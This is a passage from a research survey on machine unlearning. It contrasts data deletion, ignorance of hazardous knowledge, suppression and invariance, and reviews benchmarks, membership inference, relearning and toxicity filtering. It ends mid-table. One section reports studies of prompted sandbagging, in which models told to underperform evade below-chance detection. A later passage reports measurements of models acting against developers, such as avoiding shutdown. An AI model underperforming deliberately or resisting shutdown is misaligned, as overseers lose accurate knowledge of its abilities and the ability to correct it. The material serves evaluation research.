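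Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing practice with multiple-choice tests. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents with the hazardous ones removed. Both improved by only about 2 percentage points on the 868 questions, so the filtered model's lower score probably reflects missing knowledge.

For the screener, multiple-choice accuracy is beside the point, because an invariant model may know a great deal about gender.

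### Why a score below chance is suspicious

Someone who doesn't know the correct answers on a multiple-choice test cannot reliably avoid them. A person who guesses on 100 four-choice questions will get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,000 attempts, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is deliberately avoiding them.

Psychologists use this to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory or one of their senses. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that real impairment gives scores around chance, while people who fake it tend to avoid the correct answers and score lower. But many fakers deliberately answer at random, and the test misses them.

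Language models can escape detection in a similar way. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on ten-choice questions in four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance (10%). Two of the models largely did not follow the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, answered E or F 58% of the time, whatever the question. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy was 33 percentage points higher than without the instruction to underperform.

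At least one of the models could avoid correct answers. When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, Qwen-2.5-7B's score in economics fell from 54.6% to 2.4%. So although a very low score strongly suggests hidden knowledge, a higher score is only weak evidence of ignorance.

A model that doesn't know the answers can also score below chance if it prefers certain letters. If it always answers "A" and "A" is correct for only 15% of the questions, it will score 15%. Testers can rule this out by shuffling the options. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) uses shuffling to test whether a model's choices follow the letter or the content. It treats clustering on certain letters as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance, though a more capable model could imitate a normal pattern.

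If the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions is right 46% of the time, the other three are each right 18% of the time on average. A model that avoided the longest answer for some unrelated reason would therefore score about 18% without any knowledge of biology. Over 1,273 questions, that is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be chance. A tester who finds a score below 25% should check whether answer length explains it before concluding that the model has hidden knowledge.

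Some unlearned models score badly because they no longer respond to the questions properly. *Leak@k* added a fifth option to WMDP, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and a model edited with NPO chose it more than 90% of the time. When asked to write its answers, the same model produced gibberish. We therefore can't tell from its low score on the original four options what it would have picked if it had responded properly.

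*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) measures how evenly a model divides its probability between "yes" and "no" when it answers questions about a person it should have forgotten. A model with no information should be close to an even split, which has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.69. One method reached 0.65. With another, the model learned to answer "yes" whenever the person's name came up. An even split is more convincing evidence of forgetting than a low score, but developers can also train a model to produce an even split.

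### Refusals

The share of requests a model refuses measures its behaviour. It is useful for testing suppression, and comparing refusal rates between groups of users can reveal a failure of invariance. But it can mislead as a measure of ignorance, because an ignorant model may not recognise a dangerous request and may try to help. Yoon and colleagues note that a model retrained without some of its data may invent plausible answers because it lacks the facts. Such a model could be ignorant without refusing any requests.

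### Membership inference

An adversary uses a membership inference attack to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The simplest version works because models usually predict text they were trained on better than similar text they weren't trained on. Like the observer, this adversary wants to learn something about a person, but the evidence is in the weights.

The attack is a natural test of data deletion because a model should treat a properly deleted record like any other unseen record. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) proves a version of this: if a forget set is large and chosen at random, a model that never trained on it will almost certainly have about the same accuracy on it as on ordinary test data. Pushing accuracy on the forget set much lower is a mistake, because an attacker can then identify the deleted records by the model's unusually poor performance on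 them.

Dorna and colleagues' results on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, show how far this goal can differ from ignorance. The forgetting score below is higher when the model shows less knowledge of the forget set. The privacy score, which is based on membership inference, is higher when the model is more like one retrained without the forget set.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
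| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, has the best score for forgetting and the worst for privacy. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, forgets much less but behaves more like the retrained model, so a company that has to honour a deletion request should prefer it. GradDiff's forgetting score might appeal to a developer worried about weapons, but Che and colleagues found that their GradDiff models often had trouble producing fluent text.

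The attacks are also unstable. Dorna and colleagues tested them on 30 models that had trained on the facts in the forget set and 30 that had not, and most of the attacks distinguished the two groups well. But the attacks' results shifted considerably when the researchers stored unlearned models' weights at lower precision, which adds no knowledge to a model.

Someone who wants to make a pathogen has no reason to care whether a given paper was in the training data, as long as the model can explain the paper's contents. A screener can still favour men even if it passes every membership test.

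### Comparison with a retrained model

The retrained model is the right standard for data deletion even when it still gives the "forgotten" answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a considerable share of the retrained model's responses on TOFU contained the target information, even though the model had never seen the questions in the forget set. Some of these answers would be hard to guess. The paper suggests that the retained and deleted examples are similar enough for the model to infer some of the answers. An unlearned model could therefore match the retrained model perfectly and reveal just as much.

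The comparison is still useful for finding influence that a test on the deleted questions would miss. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained its model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and then has to remove them. The model could pass a simple test by refusing to answer the questions in that data set. But if it solves unfamiliar problems better than a model that never saw the solutions, the data still influence it. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend using new problems to test skills that the forget set may have taught. This is good advice for hazardous knowledge too, since an attacker will seldom ask the exact questions in a benchmark.

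Retraining offers no such standard for the screener, since matching a retrained model that is still biased would preserve the bias.

### Relearning speed

As with ELM's fine-tuning test, a relearning result needs a comparison with a model that was trained without the material and then given the same further training. For example, accuracy might rise by 10 points in that model and by 40 in the unlearned one.

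Dorna and colleagues turn this comparison into a ratio,

$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ref}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ are the two improvements. They use it to grade tests of unlearning: a test is unreliable if the models it passes then relearn much faster than the retrained one. In the example, $R$ is 0.25. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, prefer a symmetric version,

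$$R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{ref}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ref}}|},$$

which gives 0.4 in the same example. The two formulas disagree more sharply about a model that relearns slowly. If the unlearned model improves by only 2 points, the first formula gives a perfect 1 and the second gives 0.33. The symmetric version suits data deletion, where any departure from the retrained model is an error. For ignorance, slow relearning is no defect, so the first version fits better.

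Neither formula measures whether an attacker can afford an attack. An attacker who can teach a model virology for $100 doesn't care whether the model is recovering old knowledge or learning it for the first time. A model may also relearn slowly because it is broken. In Che and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, the TAR method had the best result, holding accuracy on hazardous biology to 36% after the most effective attack. But it scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

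Relearning is a poor test of invariance. A fair screener would soon become biased if somebody trained it on biased decisions, because the applications contain signs of gender, but that doesn't make its current decisions unfair.

### Traces in the parameters

Another approach is to look for the knowledge in the weights directly. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, built a benchmark called ConceptVectors for this purpose and presented it at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Part of each layer in a language model computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

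$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j,$$

where the vectors $v_j$ are parameters and the input determines the weights $m_j$. Multiplying one of these vectors by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. For some vectors, the highest-scoring tokens have an obvious theme, such as "Harry", "Hog" and "wand".

The researchers had GPT-4 look for such themes and checked the best candidates by hand. They then added noise to each vector and kept the vector only if the noise changed the model's answers about that concept much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 285 vectors, 105 in LLaMA-2-7B and 180 in OLMo-7B.

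To test an unlearning method, they compared each vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning, dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. For gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods, this ratio was at least 0.98 in LLaMA, meaning that about 198 or more of the 200 tokens stayed the same, and about 0.96 to 0.97 in OLMo. The models' answers about the concepts still changed a great deal, so these methods seem to have suppressed the knowledge without removing this trace of it. Prompts that bypassed the unlearning also made the models use the vectors more strongly.

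Adding noise directly to the right vector cut the overlap to 0.06 in LLaMA. The model's answers about the concept changed less than after gradient ascent, probably because other parameters also held some of the knowledge. Hong, Yu and colleagues therefore consider damaging the vector necessary but not sufficient for full removal.

Even "necessary" may be too strong, because a method could break the path that leads to a vector and leave the vector itself intact. Standard RMU scored 0.999, as expected if it edited only earlier layers. In that case, an unchanged vector shows only that the knowledge might be recoverable, and an attack is needed to confirm that it is. The benchmark also includes only concepts with a clear vector, which a virology protocol may not have, and the researchers warn that rarer knowledge may be stored less neatly.

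Lee, Kim and Jo test whether the original model can still recover the knowledge from an unlearned model's representations. They run the original model on a fact from the forget set, replace its representation at one layer with the retrained model's, and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer drops. They then do the same with the unlearned model's representation and divide the second drop by the first. If the drops are 2 and 0.5, the score for that layer is 0.25. They average the scores over the layers that matter. An average of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is gone as completely as in the retrained model.

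On TOFU, models that had never seen 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored about 0.15, 0.50 and 1, which is encouraging. The score also did best overall among 20 tests compared on 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-weight model. It could still miss knowledge that an unlearned model stores in a new form that its own later layers can read but the original model's cannot. It also needs a retrained model, so it would be hard to use for hazardous knowledge in a large model.

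Finding a trace of gender in a screener's weights would not show that its scores depend on gender, as the letter screener illustrates.

### What the main benchmarks compare with

The best-known benchmarks set quite different standards under the same name. The table follows Yoon and colleagues' reading of them:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Similarity to a retrained model |
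| MUSE | News articles and books | Similarity to a retrained model for privacy; little overlap with the original text or answers for memorisation |
| RWKU | Facts about famous people | Failure to produce the facts under various prompts and attacks |
| WMDP | Knowledge close to weapons | Low accuracy on multiple-choice questions |

TOFU measures the probability the model assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones, then uses a statistical test to check whether the results have the same distribution as the retrained model's. Several later papers use TOFU's questions without the retrained model and count a method as successful if the model stops giving the right answers, which tests suppression rather than data deletion. MUSE mixes the two standards. Its privacy measure uses the retrained model, but its memorisation measure treats a lower score as better, even though a retrained model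 would not score zero.

Yoon and colleagues reasonably conclude that RWKU and WMDP measure suppression, but the lack of a retrained model matters less when the goal is ignorance than when it is deletion, since a retrained model may itself be dangerous. RWKU tests extraction thoroughly, but its facts are about celebrities and anyone can look them up. WMDP covers the right subjects, but its standard score comes from asking each question once, with no attack and no comparison with a person who has only a search engine. None of the four benchmarks tests invariance to an attribute such as gender.

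WMDP is also a poor test of deletion. *SHRED* (2026) estimates that the documents in its forget set could have taught a model the answers to at most 46.1% of the cyber questions. The estimate includes any question whose answer shares a keyword with a document. When the researchers checked the first five matches, only one document contained the relevant knowledge. If a method lowers the score on questions that the documents don't cover, it has removed or suppressed something the model learned elsewhere.

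### What a failed attack can show

A test that finds little bias can be strong evidence that the screener will show little bias in ordinary use. A tester who gives the screener 20,000 applications from men and 20,000 from women can measure the gap in selection rates to within about 1 percentage point. If the gap is close to zero and the sample resembles future applicants, the gap will probably stay small, because nobody is choosing applications to make the screener fail.

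An attacker chooses how to attack a model, and Che and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Testers can't try every prompt, because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Their results show how low the bound can be. After circuit breaking, a model scored 26% on hazardous biology. The best of five prompt attacks raised this only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, not far below the original model's 70%. Some of that gain may be new learning, because some of the attacks trained the model on biology papers. Still, a tester who tried only prompts would have seen no sign of the gain.

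"Invariance and Ignorance" suggests testing models the way engineers test buildings, under more stress than anyone expects in use. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning attacks usually recovered more than prompt attacks did, so a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand unfamiliar prompts too. This pattern is based only on the attacks tested, and a new kind of prompt could be an exception.

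Failed probes have the same limitation. The best attack on a representation gives only a lower bound on what it leaks, so an attack that does no better than chance may just be weak. He and colleagues add that an average over several groups can hide one group in which the attack works well, so they recommend checking each group separately.

These lower bounds matter most for irreversible releases. A hospital that has shared its representations, or a company that has published its model's weights, cannot stop people from trying methods developed after the tests. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if a new attack works.

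## Toxic language, stereotypes and other cases that mix the goals

A company that wants its chatbot to stop insulting customers may also call the fix "unlearning", although an insult is neither an attribute of an applicant nor a secret. Three questions help to sort such requests:

- Is the target a property of the input, or something the model has learned?
- May the model use the item if the prompt supplies it?
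- Does one extraction count as failure?

For gender in the CV screener, the answers are "input", "no" and "usually not". For hazardous knowledge in the biology assistant, they are "learned", "yes" and "yes". Other requests have a different mix of answers.

### A tendency, not a body of facts

Models learn toxic language from their training text, but it is hardly secret. If a model's ignorance is judged against a person without a model, every chatbot counts as ignorant of insults, because anyone can write one unaided. The company wants to reduce its chatbot's tendency to be abusive when nobody asked for abuse. If this happens in one conversation in a thousand and the company handles a million a day, a thousand customers are insulted every day. A single insult that took a user an hour to coax out matters much less. The model should also be able to interpret toxic language in the prompt, since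 a moderator may ask it whether a post is abusive.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) asked early on whether language models can ever fully "forget" the toxic text they trained on. Further training made the models it tested less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but some prompts still led them to produce it.

Atil and colleagues argue that removing knowledge and removing toxicity call for different training objectives. They first tried their objective for hazardous knowledge, a variant of RMU, on toxic text, and toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They then designed one specifically for toxicity. At each of several layers, they trained a linear probe to distinguish toxic from harmless text, which gave a direction $d_i$ for layer $i$. Training then minimised

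$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{toxic}}}\Big[\sum_{i \in I}\big(M^i(x)\cdot d_i\big)^2\Big],$$

where $M^i(x)$ is the representation of the last token of a toxic text $x$ at layer $i$, and $I$ is the set of chosen layers. The loss is zero when every representation is at right angles to its layer's toxicity direction. The researchers used nine layers, because the directions differed a good deal from one layer to another. In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, toxicity fell by 6–24%.

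This is weaker support for separate objectives than it seems, because RMU acts at one layer and the new objective at nine. When Atil and colleagues applied the new objective to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed close to its original level. RMU may therefore have failed because it acted at too few layers. A fair comparison would apply both objectives to the same number of layers.

Their objective for knowledge also did poorly at removing knowledge. Besides failing on Llama, it raised Qwen's combined score for forgetting and general ability only from 0.30 to 0.33, and they report no relearning test. Since the objective barely removes knowledge from some models, its failure on toxicity doesn't show much. The gains on toxicity were also modest once the score included general ability, at 0.09 for Llama and 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three models.

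The new objective resembles erasing an attribute, since it removes a linear signal that a text is toxic. That could make a model worse at recognising abuse, which a moderator would notice. Recognising abuse may also help a model avoid it.

### When filtering out harmful text backfires

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. All the models then received the same kind of safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safeguards by accident. After the fine-tuning, a model trained on unselected text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. The researchers suggest that the second model complied more often because it had never seen unsafe material and so had not learned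 how to respond to it.

Adding material worked better than removing it. Putting back harmful texts that a language model had rewritten with explanations and context lowered compliance with harmful requests to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when such measures begin. Models were often most robust when the measures started 20% to 60% of the way through training, after an initial phase of safe text.

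Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested toxic language more directly. They trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a toxicity direction as it runs. These are average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests:

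| Treatment after training | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on little abusive text represents abuse in a direction that overlaps with the directions of unrelated concepts, so steering against abuse disturbs those concepts too. In a toy network, a feature's overlap, measured as its largest absolute cosine similarity to any other feature, fell as examples of the feature became more common. Probes for toxicity were also more accurate in the models trained on 4chan text. Increasing the share of abusive text beyond about 10% made steering less effective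 again.

Exposure hardly changed the model's resistance to deliberate attack. Without steering, an automated search for prompts that produce harmful answers succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the exposed one. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% and 38.5% of the time, a gap that could well be chance with 200 prompts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that exposure makes models harder to attack, though it is good evidence that exposure makes toxicity easier to reduce.

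### Does filtering work only for precise knowledge?

These findings seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering gave the most durable protection. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the targets differ. Scientific facts are precise, and a model can learn them only from a small share of its training documents. Toxicity, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere in its training data. They therefore expect filtering to build strong safeguards against unwanted knowledge but not against unwanted tendencies. They call this speculation, but they also tested some of Maini and colleagues' models, and the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

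Part of the contrast may come from what counts as failure. If an attacker gets past a filtered model's refusals and asks for a virology protocol, the model may comply but get it wrong because it lacks the knowledge, in which case the filtering has still worked. With insults, complying is itself the failure, so a model that can write them has only its refusals to rely on.

Refusing also seems to require less understanding when the target is knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical knowledge from training data, then taught the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Models learned this well when the data had been filtered token by token, but filtering whole documents made it harder. According to the paper, such a model only has to recognise a question it can't answer. By contrast, earlier studies found that models trained on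 less toxic text were worse at identifying toxicity.

Experiments with image generators also partly fit the hypothesis. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models still produced unsafe images when a filter had removed every training image it flagged. Fine-tuning on only safe data then raised the rate of unsafe images in every condition. But the rate depended on how much unsafe material the training data contained, so filtering reduced unsafe output without eliminating it.

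The best evidence against a strict version comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes O'Brien. They studied a different tendency, a model's readiness to act against its developers' intentions, for example by avoiding shutdown. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights and gave them thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, so filtering can change a tendency. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced it to 9%.

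After identical further training as chatbots, the unfiltered and filtered models were closer together, with rates of 35% and 31%. The model with the good examples had the lowest rate, 13%. A model that had seen extra examples of bad behaviour throughout its training also did better than the unfiltered and filtered models, at 27%, but the rate was about 45% when the bad examples came only near the end of the original training. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and each version was trained only once, so some of the differences may be accidental.

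Filtering can also help during fine-tuning. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) removed examples that seemed likely to cause misbehaviour from a set of ordinary conversations. Training on the rest added less misbehaviour, on the paper's multiple-choice test, than training on all the conversations or a random half of them. The experiment tested what a small data set adds to a finished model, so it doesn't show that filtering the original training data would have the same effect.

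A model trained without toxic text would directly refute the claim about toxicity if it stayed less toxic than an unfiltered model after both went through the same safety training, harmless fine-tuning and deliberate attacks. The claim about knowledge would fail if filtered models quickly regained precise facts without a source for them, perhaps by inferring them from ordinary science.

The hypothesis also combines two differences that an experiment could separate. O'Brien and colleagues' facts are both precise and rare, while toxicity is vague and common. Suppose one forum has invented a slur that appears nowhere else. Filtering out the forum should leave a model unable to produce that slur, though it will still be able to produce other rude language. Conversely, ordinary programming material teaches much of what a hacker has to know, so filtering may fail to remove hacking skills even though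 the target is knowledge. If experiments bore this out, the success of filtering would depend on how many documents teach something and whether a model can reconstruct it from the rest.

### Four more cases

The sorting questions have these answers for four other common requests:

| Target | Input or learned? | May the model use it from the prompt? | Is one extraction a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
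| Stereotypes | A person's group is in the input; the stereotype is learned | To recognise or discuss it, but not to judge someone | No |
| An artist's style | Learned, unless the user uploads a picture | The artist would probably object | Seldom |
| Private facts about a person | Usually learned | Yes, if the user has a right to them | Yes |
| A concept with safe and unsafe uses | The concept is learned; the user's purpose is in the input | For safe purposes | Depends on the harm |

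### Stereotypes

A model that screens job applicants should not mark down a nurse because of a stereotype about women, but a model that moderates content has to know the stereotype to recognise a joke that relies on it. The right goal is to make the decisions invariant to the stereotype and leave the knowledge in place. Karvonen and Marks' edit to hiring decisions came close to this.

A model ignorant of the stereotype would be a worse moderator, and making a model less aware of the group can backfire. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training meant to make it helpful and harmless. When prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with negative words and "white" with positive ones, agreement fell from 49.6% before alignment to 8.1% after. When prompts only asked it to match the words, the model linked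 "black" with the negative word in 64.1% of answers before alignment and 91.4% after, compared with about 50% for an unbiased model.

The researchers' explanation is that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours in the matching task, so its training about race has no effect. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure dropped to 38.5%. They also took a smaller Llama model's activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the matching task. Making the model *more* aware of race in this way reduced the biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%.

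However, a model could give the same answers in the matching task without any racial stereotype if it treated the words purely as colours, since many revolvers are black and English has phrases such as "a black mood". The study is better evidence that safeguards depend on recognising race than that alignment makes models more racist.

### An artist's style

Suppose a painter wants an image generator to stop imitating her. If she objects to the use of her paintings as training data, she is asking for data deletion. The generator may still produce similar work after the deletion because it also learned from her imitators. If she objects to the generator's imitations, she wants something closer to ignorance of her style.

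Invariance to her name would achieve little, because the generator would ignore "in the style of" followed by her name, but a user could still describe her brushwork and colours. Ignorance also leaves a gap. An ignorant model may use what the prompt supplies, so a user can upload one of her paintings and ask for another like it. Preventing that requires a filter on uploads or outputs. Invariance is the right goal for a system that identifies what a painting shows. That system should recognise a horse whoever painted it, though it may know a great deal about styles.

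A painter's style is difficult to remove from a model because the paintings that teach it the style also teach it about horses and meadows. *Pristine Models* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty with unsafe images. Its method splits the prompts during training so that the shared part of the network learns ordinary content and a detachable module learns the unsafe concept. A developer might try the same with a style, though it would be hard to decide which features of a painted horse belong to the horse and which to the painter's style.

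### Private facts

If a chatbot has learned someone's home address, the right goal is ignorance, and even one disclosure is a failure. Deleting the person's own records may not be enough, because a local newspaper may have printed the address. But an address is precise, appears in few documents and is hard to deduce, so filtering should work unusually well if a developer can find those documents.

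A model that treats everybody alike could still give out everybody's address, so invariance does not protect privacy. It could also harm users, such as a patient who pastes in a letter from her doctor and wants advice that takes her diagnosis into account. A model whose answers did not depend on the diagnosis could not give her that advice.

If a chatbot suppresses information only about people who have asked for removal, each refusal to discuss a person reveals that they made such a request.

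Private facts that are in the input, like the chest tubes in the X-rays, call for a form of invariance instead.

### Concepts with safe and unsafe uses

A company may want its assistant to explain phishing to staff who have to recognise it, but not to write phishing emails for criminals. Making the assistant ignorant of phishing would remove both uses. Making it invariant to the user's purpose would mean giving both groups the same help. The company wants the assistant to keep the knowledge and use it selectively, which is a form of suppression.

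In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a benchmark for this goal, which they call safe unlearning. It contains 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. In each pair, one text uses the concept harmfully and the other uses it harmlessly. They contrast safe unlearning with privacy, where removing specific records is often suitable.

They fine-tuned models on both kinds of text, then applied unlearning methods to the harmful ones. A language model scored the answers to harmful requests for harmfulness and the answers to benign requests for helpfulness, from 0 to 1. "Contextual separation" is the second score minus the first. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

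| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of text | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Original, fine-tuned on benign texts only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Original, fine-tuned on benign texts and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

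Gradient ascent removes too much, so the model is no longer harmful but also not very helpful. RMU did best of the unlearning methods on this model, with half the separation of the model trained only on benign texts.

That model is a demanding comparison, but it isn't ignorant of harmful subjects, because the original Llama had already learned about hacking and fraud from its general training. The original Llama also gave few harmful answers before Kale and Harris changed anything. Fine-tuning it on benign texts kept harmful answers rare and made its answers more helpful. The unlearning methods started from a model that had just been trained to give harmful answers. Training on refusals also beat every unlearning method on separation, as expected if the goal is selective behaviour.

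The scores may overstate how well all the methods work. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the benign ones, so a model might distinguish them partly by style. The test requests also resemble the training texts, and Kale and Harris leave attacks and relearning to other benchmarks. The obvious attack is to present a harmful request as a benign one, such as by asking for a realistic phishing email for staff training. A model that keeps the concept can always write that email, so its safety depends on how well it judges the request.

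The benchmark excludes subjects such as bioterrorism, where even seeking information may be harmful. A developer may accept the loss of some legitimate uses in those subjects and aim for ignorance. The loss would be too great for phishing, which thousands of security teams have to understand.

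## Where research papers merge the goals, and proposals to separate them

Several papers pursue one goal but use the vocabulary of the other. This does no harm if their measurements fit their claims, so it is worth checking the experiments before calling a paper confused.

### Two meanings of "concept erasure"

Researchers use "concept erasure" both for removing an attribute from representations, as LEACE does, and for stopping an image generator from drawing something. Suppose two developers each erase "horse". One applies LEACE to a network's representations of photographs, so that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess about which ones show a horse. But the network's weights haven't changed, so a generator built on the same network could draw horses as well as before. The other developer edits a generator until requests for a horse produce something else, which doesn't stop a classifier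 from recognising a horse in a photograph.

LEACE's claims match its measurements. Its full title includes the phrase "perfect linear concept erasure", and the word "linear" limits the claim to the predictors its proof covers. For the other meaning of concept erasure, Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on image generators by Rohit Gandikota (later lead author of the ELM paper) and others. Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers usually judge such methods by what the model produces. If a generator stops drawing horses, that is evidence of suppression, but it doesn't show whether a different prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring the horses back.

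Triantafillou and colleagues discuss concept erasure in only a short paragraph, but they make the main point there, that the criteria for success differ. A guarantee about representations may hold only against a chosen class of predictors, while generators are tested on their outputs. Neither requires the edited model's weights to resemble those of a model trained without the concept.

Circuit breaking can cause similar confusion. It makes a model's representations of hazardous text point at right angles to the originals, which can sound like LEACE's removal of a direction. But the new representations may still contain the same information, and there is no proof that they don't. Even LEACE's proof covers only the current representations, which an attacker can change by fine-tuning the network. This resemblance caused no problem in *Deep Ignorance* because the paper judged circuit breaking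 by attacks that included fine-tuning.

### A network's "memory" of glasses

Guo and colleagues want attribute unlearning to eliminate "the model's memory of the target attributes", such as whether somebody in a photograph wears glasses. They introduce the idea by warning that trained models may have memories of diagnoses, bank statements and facial images, all of which are information about people in the training data. But a face-recognition network can detect that a woman who isn't in its training data wears glasses without any memory of her, because the glasses are in the photograph.

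Their experiments concern the photograph too. They split a network into an extractor, which produces representations, and a classifier. A small extra network estimates how much the representation reveals about the attribute, and training reduces this while preserving other information about the image. To test the result, they imagined an attacker who has some representations labelled with the attribute and trains a new network to predict it. These are results for the smallest of their three networks:

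| Task and attribute to hide | Attacker's accuracy, before → after (%) | Task accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender; hide race (FairFace) | 31.1 → 13.5 | 83.3 → 79.5 |
| Smiling; hide sex (CelebA) | 63.9 → 51.4 | 79.0 → 78.3 |

FairFace has seven categories of race, so guessing is right about 14% of the time. The figures support the claim that this attacker can no longer read the attribute, but the attack may have been weak. A person's sex is obvious from most faces, yet the attacker was right only 64% of the time before unlearning. Either the smile detector had already discarded most of that information or the attacker failed to find it.

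The paper's references to memory matter more for its legal claims. Guo and colleagues present their method as a response to laws that let people have their data removed, but they didn't test whether the network had memorised anyone's photograph. A network could hide people's sex in all its representations and still allow a membership inference attack to reveal that a particular woman was in the training data, in which case the method would not have helped her if she had asked for her data to be removed.

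They also tried to build a reference model, which is normally missing when the thing to be unlearned is an attribute. They used a tool that highlights the parts of an image a network relies on, cut out the parts that showed the attribute, and retrained on what was left. After they removed the signs of sex from the celebrity photographs, the new network detected smiles 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, apparently because too little of the face remained.

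### Gender and bioweapons in one objective

The clearest merger of the two goals is in *MPSelectTune* (July 2026), where Nag, Das and colleagues treat gender and knowledge of bioweapons as two examples of a "concept" to remove from a language model. They trace this task back to methods such as LEACE, but say those methods don't carry over directly because a language model's predictions depend so much on the prompt.

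Their prompts ask for two answers at once. One version asks for the profession and the gender of the person in a short biography, and another pairs an ordinary science question with a WMDP question on biology. The 12 types of prompt differ in how many worked examples they include and how the researchers chose those examples. Training rewards correct answers to the main question and penalises correct answers about the concept. The researchers then find the type of prompt that still gets the most correct answers about the concept, and train again on that type alone.

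The penalty has an odd property. If the model gives probability $p$ to the true gender in a biography, the formula for the penalty simplifies to

$$L_C = \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

The penalty is 0.33 when the model gives both genders equal probability ($p = 0.5$), and zero when it gives all the probability to the wrong gender. The stated aim is to make the answers random, but training rewards the model for being wrong. The paper's examples also treat wrong answers as successes. One biography calls a chiropractor "she", and the answer that counts as unlearning is "Chiropractor, Male". In all five examples, the preferred method names the opposite gender. A model that did this every time would reveal gender perfectly, since anyone could reverse its answers. Average accuracy stayed close to 50%, so training didn't produce a model that always names the opposite gender.

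Nag and colleagues conclude that their models predict professions without using gender. Their data allow a better test of this than asking the model to name the gender, because they also measured accuracy on people whose gender is unusual for their profession, such as male nurses and female doctors. A model that relies on gender should do worse on these people. The last column below shows the difference between the two accuracies for Llama 2. SKU is an earlier unlearning method.

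| Model | Names the gender correctly (%) | Profession, everyone (%) | Profession, unusual cases (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.4 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 2.8 |
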